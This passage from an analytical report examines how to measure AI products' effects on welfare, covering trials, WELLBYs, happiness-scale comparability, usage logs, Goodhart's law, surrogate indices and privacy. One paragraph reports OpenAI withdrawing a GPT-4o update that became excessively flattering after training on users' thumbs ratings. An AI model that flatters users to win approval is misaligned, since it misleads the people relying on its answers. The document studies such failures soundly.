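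In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomized 486 students at three American colleges to get access to Flourish, a well-being app, or to carry on as usual. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 SD, and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ between the groups. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, which means much of the decline among app users would have happened without the app.

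Because the control group got nothing, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the app's advice from the pleasure of being given something and asked how one feels. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The app encourages people to contact others, for instance by giving someone a compliment. If it does reduce loneliness, that design may be the reason, in which case the result would not carry over to a companion that encourages people to stay and chat.

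These trials are compatible with the withdrawal experiment because they mostly tested a few minutes a day of assigned conversation over a few weeks, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed a tool that people had built into their work and errands. Non-randomized studies can follow people for longer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being and spent less time with people in person. But the researchers measured engagement, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so any of the three could have driven the others. In the large Facebook experiment, estimates from the usual non-experimental methods differed from the randomized ones in unpredictable directions.

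### From life satisfaction to a policy unit

A government deciding whether to subsidise or restrict an AI product needs to compare a small change in well-being with the cost of the policy. Some economists use the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person, for one year. If a policy raises the life satisfaction of $N$ people by $d$ standard deviations for $T$ years, and one standard deviation is $s$ points, then

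$$\text{WELLBYs} = N \times d \times s \times T$$

The British Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being, a supplement to its *Green Book*, values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Analysts can derive such a figure from the value the government already puts on a year of healthy life, or from the extra income that would raise life satisfaction by the same amount.

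If leaving Facebook for four weeks raised life satisfaction by 0.09 SD, the same as the whole well-being index, and one SD is 2 points, the gain is 0.09 × 2 × 4/52, or about 0.014 WELLBYs per person. At the Treasury's figure, that is worth about £180. The participants had all asked for \$102 or less to leave, but this calculation implies that most of them should have been willing to pay for the break.

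Unlike sums of willingness to accept, WELLBYs do not give a gain more weight because the person is rich. They also show that a trial can find no significant effect even when the total effect across a population is large. If AI changed the life satisfaction of 115 million American users by 0.02 SD for a year, the total would be 4.6 million WELLBYs, worth about £60 billion. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small.

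Researchers sometimes convert other outcomes into life satisfaction, for example by using a survey to estimate how much happier less lonely people are. Doing this with the AI withdrawal trial would be a mistake, because Zhao and colleagues measured general well-being directly and found no significant change. Converting the loneliness result would give an estimated benefit that the direct measure did not detect.

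### Is one person's 7 another person's 7?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that a point means the same for everybody. If one man uses the whole scale and another never answers below 6 or above 8, the same improvement in their lives might move the first by 2 points and the second by 0.4, so the sum would count the first man's gain five times as heavily. A lottery gives both groups similar mixtures of the two types, so the comparison between groups is still fair on average. The problem remains when a policy helps one kind of person and harms another, or when officials compare policies for different populations.

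The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a deeper objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Answers to a happiness question rank people, but they don't show how large the differences in happiness between answers are. If those differences are unequal, the group with the higher average score may have the lower average happiness. Suppose everyone with AI answers 6, while half of the people without it answer 4 and half answer 9. The group without AI has the higher average score, 6.5, but it is less happy on average if the difference in happiness between 4 and 6 is larger than the difference between 6 and 9.

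| What answers of 4, 6 and 9 are really worth | Average with AI | Average without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 and 9 (equal steps) | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 3, 6 and 7 (steps shrink towards the top) | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Both rows have the same answers but opposite rankings. Bond and Lang showed that well-known findings from happiness research could be reversed in a similar way.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that many of the standard results would reverse only if people used the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they don't. The philosopher Michael Plant argues that we should expect this because people who answer a survey want the researchers to understand them, and so try to use the numbers as they think others do.

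Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that people who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave them later, and that the chance of leaving changed fairly steadily from one point on the scale to the next. This is some evidence that the points are roughly evenly spaced within a population, but it does not prove that two people who both answer 7 feel the same.

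Evaluators can also check whether respacing the steps of the scale could reverse their own result. It cannot if, at every point on the scale, the share of people at or above that point is at least as large in the group without AI as in the group with it, and is larger at some point. The example in the table fails this test because more people without AI reach 9 but fewer reach 6. In a trial with an effect of 0.10 SD, chance will often obscure this pattern, so passing the test is strong evidence for the result, but failing it is only weak evidence against it.

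None of these replies helps if the product changes how people use the scale. Someone who has confided for a year in a chatbot that is always available may come to expect the same of her friends, and rate herself lonelier although she sees them as often as before. Some evidence suggests that preferences can shift this way. Shi and colleagues reanalysed the 28-day ChatGPT study and found that daily conversations on personal topics moved people's preferences away from talking to humans and towards talking to AI.

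Researchers can check whether AI has changed people's standards for loneliness by asking everyone to rate the same invented person, such as a retired bus driver who sees his daughter once a month. If the groups with and without AI give him the same score, they are probably using the scale the same way. If the AI group rates him as lonelier, part of the difference between the groups' ratings of themselves may come from a change of standards.

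## Usage data and short-term signals from deployed systems

Surveys and experiments usually cover a few hundred or a few thousand people for a few weeks, whereas the organisation that operates an AI system collects data on all its users every day. These data arrive quickly and cost almost nothing extra to collect, so operators often use them to judge whether a system is doing good. But they mostly describe what happens inside the product, so they leave out most of what determines welfare.

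### What an operator can see

An operator knows how many people use its system, how often they return, what they ask, how they rate the answers and where they give up. It can also run A/B tests, which are randomized trials that give some users one version of the product and the rest another, to measure the effects of a new version. But everyone in the test has the product, so it doesn't measure the effect of having the product at all. The operator also usually compares the groups on things it already logs, such as clicks or time spent, rather than on welfare.

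The operator cannot see people who don't use the system, what happens to users after they close it, or what they would have done without it. A grower who stops asking a chatbot about leaf blight may have cured the blight, lost the crop or found a better adviser, and the usage log would look the same in all three cases.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort conversations by topic and purpose, so no researcher read a message. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard's HBS AI Institute. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something,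 and 11% did neither.

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value by helping people make decisions. That is plausible, but the chat records contain only questions and answers. If a woman asks whether to leave her job, they do not show whether she left, whether she was happy with her decision, or whether she would otherwise have asked someone else for advice.

Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report, which covers the use of its Claude models, has the same gap. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common as usual at 6 p.m., and questions about sleep peak around 5 a.m. On the day before the American tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic does not know how many of those tax returns were correct. The January 2026 edition does measure Claude's success, but by asking Claude about the transcripts. By that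 method, a conversation in which a Kenyan shopkeeper asked for a plan to win customers and got a well-written one for cutting prices could count as a success, whether or not the plan worked.

### Whose lives the data cover

ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025. It now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is at most about a fifth of the world's adults, since some users are teenagers. The other adults include many of the people AI might harm even though they don't use it, such as a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot.

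The published data cover even fewer people. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026, updated in October) includes only accounts that individuals manage themselves, not employers' accounts or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to *OpenAI Signals* (2026), the data also exclude users who have said they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training. School pupils are therefore largely missing, although some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment on pupils in Turkey.

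Excluding some products and accounts from a sample can also distort trends. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests. Help with coding is down to 4.6%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Some programmers have probably moved to Codex or an employer's account, which the sample excludes. The number of work requests can also grow while their share falls. If total messages tripled while the share fell this far, the number of work messages would still have risen by 87%.

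Shares of messages also give more weight to people who send more messages. If nine people send one message a day and a tenth person sends 30, that person accounts for 77% of the messages. A welfare evaluation would usually count each person equally, so it needs data on each person.

### How a good metric goes bad

In February 2026, J-PAL's director, Iqbal Dhaliwal, warned governments that "dashboard success" could become "welfare failure" (Dasgupta, 2026, *J-PAL: Measure impact, not engagement with AI rollout*). By "dashboard" he meant a display of usage figures such as app downloads, not the set of life outcomes that the UN's experts proposed. He considers engagement necessary for impact but not sufficient, and gave the Kenyan business adviser as an example. About 85% of users interacted with it, but it did not detectably raise average revenue or profit.

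A metric that tracks welfare can stop doing so once a team tries to raise it. Suppose growers send more messages to a maize chatbot when they find it useful, so the early versions that receive more messages are also the ones whose users have higher incomes. The agency then tells its developers to increase messages. If they have four ideas and time to build two, they may choose the two that increase messages most, even if the others would do more for incomes.

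| Change | Messages per grower per week | Income per grower per season |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate advice on pests | +0.5 | +\$6 |
| Answers in a second local language | +0.8 | +\$8 |
| A daily reminder to open the chatbot | +1.5 | −\$1 |
| Answers that stop halfway and invite another question | +2.0 | −\$2 |

Developers who choose changes by message count will build the last two, reminders and half-answers, which raise messages by 3.5 a week and lower incomes by \$3. The first two would have raised messages by only 1.3 but incomes by \$14. Message counts were a good guide only while nobody had a reason to build reminders and half-answers, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A/B testing makes it worse because it quickly finds whichever change raises message counts most.

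The Agency Fund's updated playbook (2025) lists longer sessions and more frequent visits among the signs that users are motivated and persistent. They may well be signs of this when a tutor makes pupils think, but a tutor that explains fractions badly also keeps pupils longer. The playbook also recommends measures from outside the product, such as surveys or observers' reports, whose results a developer can't improve simply by redesigning the screen.

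*How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026), based on interviews with organisations that use AI for social purposes, found that small organisations rely on usage data and short-term signals because they can rarely afford a trial and their product keeps changing. The table shows what four of them track and how each signal could improve without anyone's life improving.

| Organisation | What it tracks | How the signal could mislead |
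|---|---|---|
| Intelehealth (telemedicine) | Consultation time, accuracy of diagnoses, appropriateness of care | Doctors hurry patients who need longer |
| Pinky Promise (women's health) | Whether patients take their medicine and symptoms clear up | Patients who are still ill stop replying |
| RightWalk Foundation (apprenticeships) | Whether users complete applications more easily | More people compete for the same places |
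| Adalat AI (courts) | Productivity | Courts decide more cases but decide them worse |

Pinky Promise's signal is the best of these, because a patient whose symptoms have gone is better off on almost any account of welfare.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known metric change began as an attempt to improve welfare. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the site would show people more posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions" and fewer that they merely scrolled past. He cited research suggesting that contact with friends improves well-being, while passive reading and watching may not. To put this into practice, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

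People also comment on and share posts that make them angry. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described internal documents in which Facebook's researchers reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe had told the company that they were posting more negative material because it now reached more people. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

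According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before. Counting angry reactions had therefore done little for the company, even by its own measure. Facebook told the *Wall Street Journal* that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which is surely true. Facebook's internal documents show that the metric stopped measuring what the company had chosen it to measure, but not how much worse off users were.

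Ratings of a chatbot's answers can fail in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that training for the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

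### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

Some outcomes arrive too late for an operator to wait for them, such as whether a pupil finishes school or what she earns at 30. A surrogate outcome is an early signal that stands in for the later one. Because a single signal seldom carries enough information, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several, in three steps:

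1. Take past data on people for whom both the early signals $S$ and the later outcome $Y$ are known, and estimate the average outcome at each value of the signals, $\mu(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$.
2. Run a trial of the new programme and record the early signals of everyone in it.
3. Replace each person's unknown future outcome with the prediction $\mu(S)$, and compare the averages:

$$\text{estimated effect} = E[\mu(S) \mid \text{access}] - E[\mu(S) \mid \text{no access}]$$

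In practice, researchers also include characteristics that people had before the trial, such as age or earlier test scores.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. First, assignment to the programme must be as good as random. Second, the relationship between signals and outcome must be the same in the past data as in the trial, which researchers call comparability. The third, surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy. Once we know a person's signals, knowing whether she was in the programme must not help us predict her later outcome. This requires the programme to affect the outcome only through the signals.

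Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. They used employment in the first year and a half to predict the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and the predictions matched what happened. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports similar success with discounts for newspaper subscribers. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Discounts that aimed only to raise revenue in the first one to six months were not detectably better than the newspaper's existing policy.

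*PROXIMA* (2026) reports that Netflix has checked the method on a larger scale. Across 200 A/B tests, predictions from the first 14 days agreed with results after 63 days 95% of the time. Of the versions that looked worth launching on the early figures, 79% still did on the later ones. The 95% is probably less impressive than it sounds, because A/B tests often find no difference on either measure. The 63-day results are also business outcomes, which don't measure how subscribers' lives are going.

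*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, found that practitioners sometimes use the term "surrogate index" loosely, for any early result they treat as an estimate of the long-run effect. The simplest such estimate is the early effect multiplied by a conversion factor.

### When a side effect breaks the index

Suppose a ministry wants to know how an AI tutor will affect exam marks at the end of the year. Records of earlier pupils, who had no tutor, show that marks average 40 plus 2 for each exercise a pupil solves per week. After six weeks of a trial, pupils without the tutor solve 10 exercises a week and pupils with it solve 15. If the earlier relationship still holds, their average marks will be 60 and 70, a gain of 10 from the tutor.

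But pupils with the tutor have also stopped asking their teacher for help. This lowers their scores by 12 marks, a loss that the exercise counts do not measure.

| | Exercises per week | Predicted mark | Actual mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tutor | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| With the tutor | 15 | 70 | 58 |

The tutor lowers marks by 2, though the index predicted a large gain. Surrogacy fails here because pupils who solve 15 exercises with the tutor average 58, while pupils who solve 15 without it would average 70.

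Adding a second signal, the number of questions pupils ask their teacher, would fix this problem. If pupils without the tutor ask four questions a week, those with it ask one, and each question is worth 4 marks, an index with both signals predicts 2 × 5 − 4 × 3 = −2. This is why Athey and colleagues combine many signals. But the tutor's software logs exercises and not classroom conversations, so the operator is likely to omit questions to the teacher. Adding signals therefore reduces the risk of a wrong prediction but does not remove it. In Nairobi, an index built on the quality of clinicians' notes would have predicted a benefit that researchers have not yet detected in patients.

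The estimated relationship between short-term signals and the later outcome can also be wrong from the start. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may affect both. Keen pupils, for example, solve more exercises and would do well in exams anyway. If half of the 2 marks per exercise reflects keenness, getting pupils to solve five more exercises raises marks by 5, not 10, even without any side effect. In the worst case, early engagement rises while the later outcome falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

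### One trial, then many A/B tests

IDinsight proposes a cycle in which a team follows an impact evaluation with quick A/B tests of each new version against the current one, keeping the better version each time. When the real outcome is slow or expensive to measure, the tests use proxies.

To check whether those proxies predicted the real outcome, the team has to choose them before the impact evaluation and record them during it. IDinsight suggests that the types of question people ask an AI business coach might be one such proxy. In the Kenyan trial, however, owners who lost from the adviser asked much the same questions as owners who gained, which is a reason to check. The changes they made in their shops would have been a better signal. IDinsight also expects proxies to show the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

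Relying on a short-term proxy instead of another trial is sound for modest changes that work in the same way as the product originally tested. If an impact evaluation has shown that growers who plant on time earn more, and a clearer weather message gets more of them to plant on time, the team can reasonably keep the message without another trial. Relying on the proxy is much less safe when a new model starts doing something that users used to do themselves. A tutor that begins to write out full solutions may raise the number of completed exercises but lower what pupils learn from each one. The team should also repeat the impact evaluation after optimising the same proxy for several rounds, even if the users and their alternatives have not changed, because each round is another chance to find a change that raises the proxy without improving welfare.

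Chance also inflates the apparent gains. Suppose a team runs 20 A/B tests of changes that do nothing, each with a standard error of 0.02 SD, and keeps every version that looks better. It will keep about ten, with an average apparent gain of 0.016 SD. These add up to an apparent improvement of 0.16 SD, when the true improvement is zero. The team can correct for this by leaving a small random group of users on the original version and comparing them with everyone else at the end, ideally on the real outcome. This measures the combined effect of all the changes, but it doesn't replace a new impact evaluation.

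### Linking usage to the rest of people's lives

Operators could answer more questions if they linked their logs to surveys or official records. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to samples of each person's sessions. About 86% said AI had made them faster, and respondents who most often handed over whole tasks were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This group reported learning as much as other users, though Anthropic acknowledges that self-reports cannot rule out a loss of skill.

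The sample limits what these answers show. Only 12% of the respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions, which excludes those who found Claude useless and stopped after one or two. About 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance above 60%, and many of those junior colleagues will not be in the sample.

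Official records would add outcomes that don't depend on anyone's memory or judgment. Suppose an operator randomly assigns one version of a system to a million people and another version to a million others, and a statistical office calculates average earnings for each group. If monthly earnings have an SD of \$2,000, the comparison could reliably detect a difference of about \$8 a month, far smaller than any of the trials of AI services could detect. The operator would need to receive only the two averages. Linking usage data to official records is most valuable when, as here, people are assigned at random.

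Linking usage data to other personal records puts privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a file that joins those conversations to tax records would be valuable to a blackmailer, an insurer or a government. In the ChatGPT study, the researchers linked usage to data on people's jobs through an outside company's "data clean room", where they could run only queries that returned totals for groups. Publishing only group averages does not fully protect people. If the monthly earnings of 100 users average \$3,000, and those of the same group without one woman average \$2,990, anyone can work out that she earns \$3,990.

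Differential privacy, which OpenAI applies to its published usage data, protects individual users by adding random noise to each figure. The noise has to be larger for smaller groups. At one common setting, with earnings capped at \$10,000 a month, it shifts average monthly earnings by about \$1 for a group of 10,000 people and about \$100 for a group of 100. Harm confined to a small group, such as users with a rare illness, is therefore the hardest to detect in protected data.

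Researchers can avoid some of the risk of linking individuals' records by matching data on groups instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which researchers can compare with national statistics. But countries differ in so many ways that the comparison needs the same assumptions as any other quasi-experiment. Outside researchers also depend on the companies for access to data. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, while the company collected the data. The groups don't get access to the conversations, but they rely on the company they are studying to collect the data correctly.
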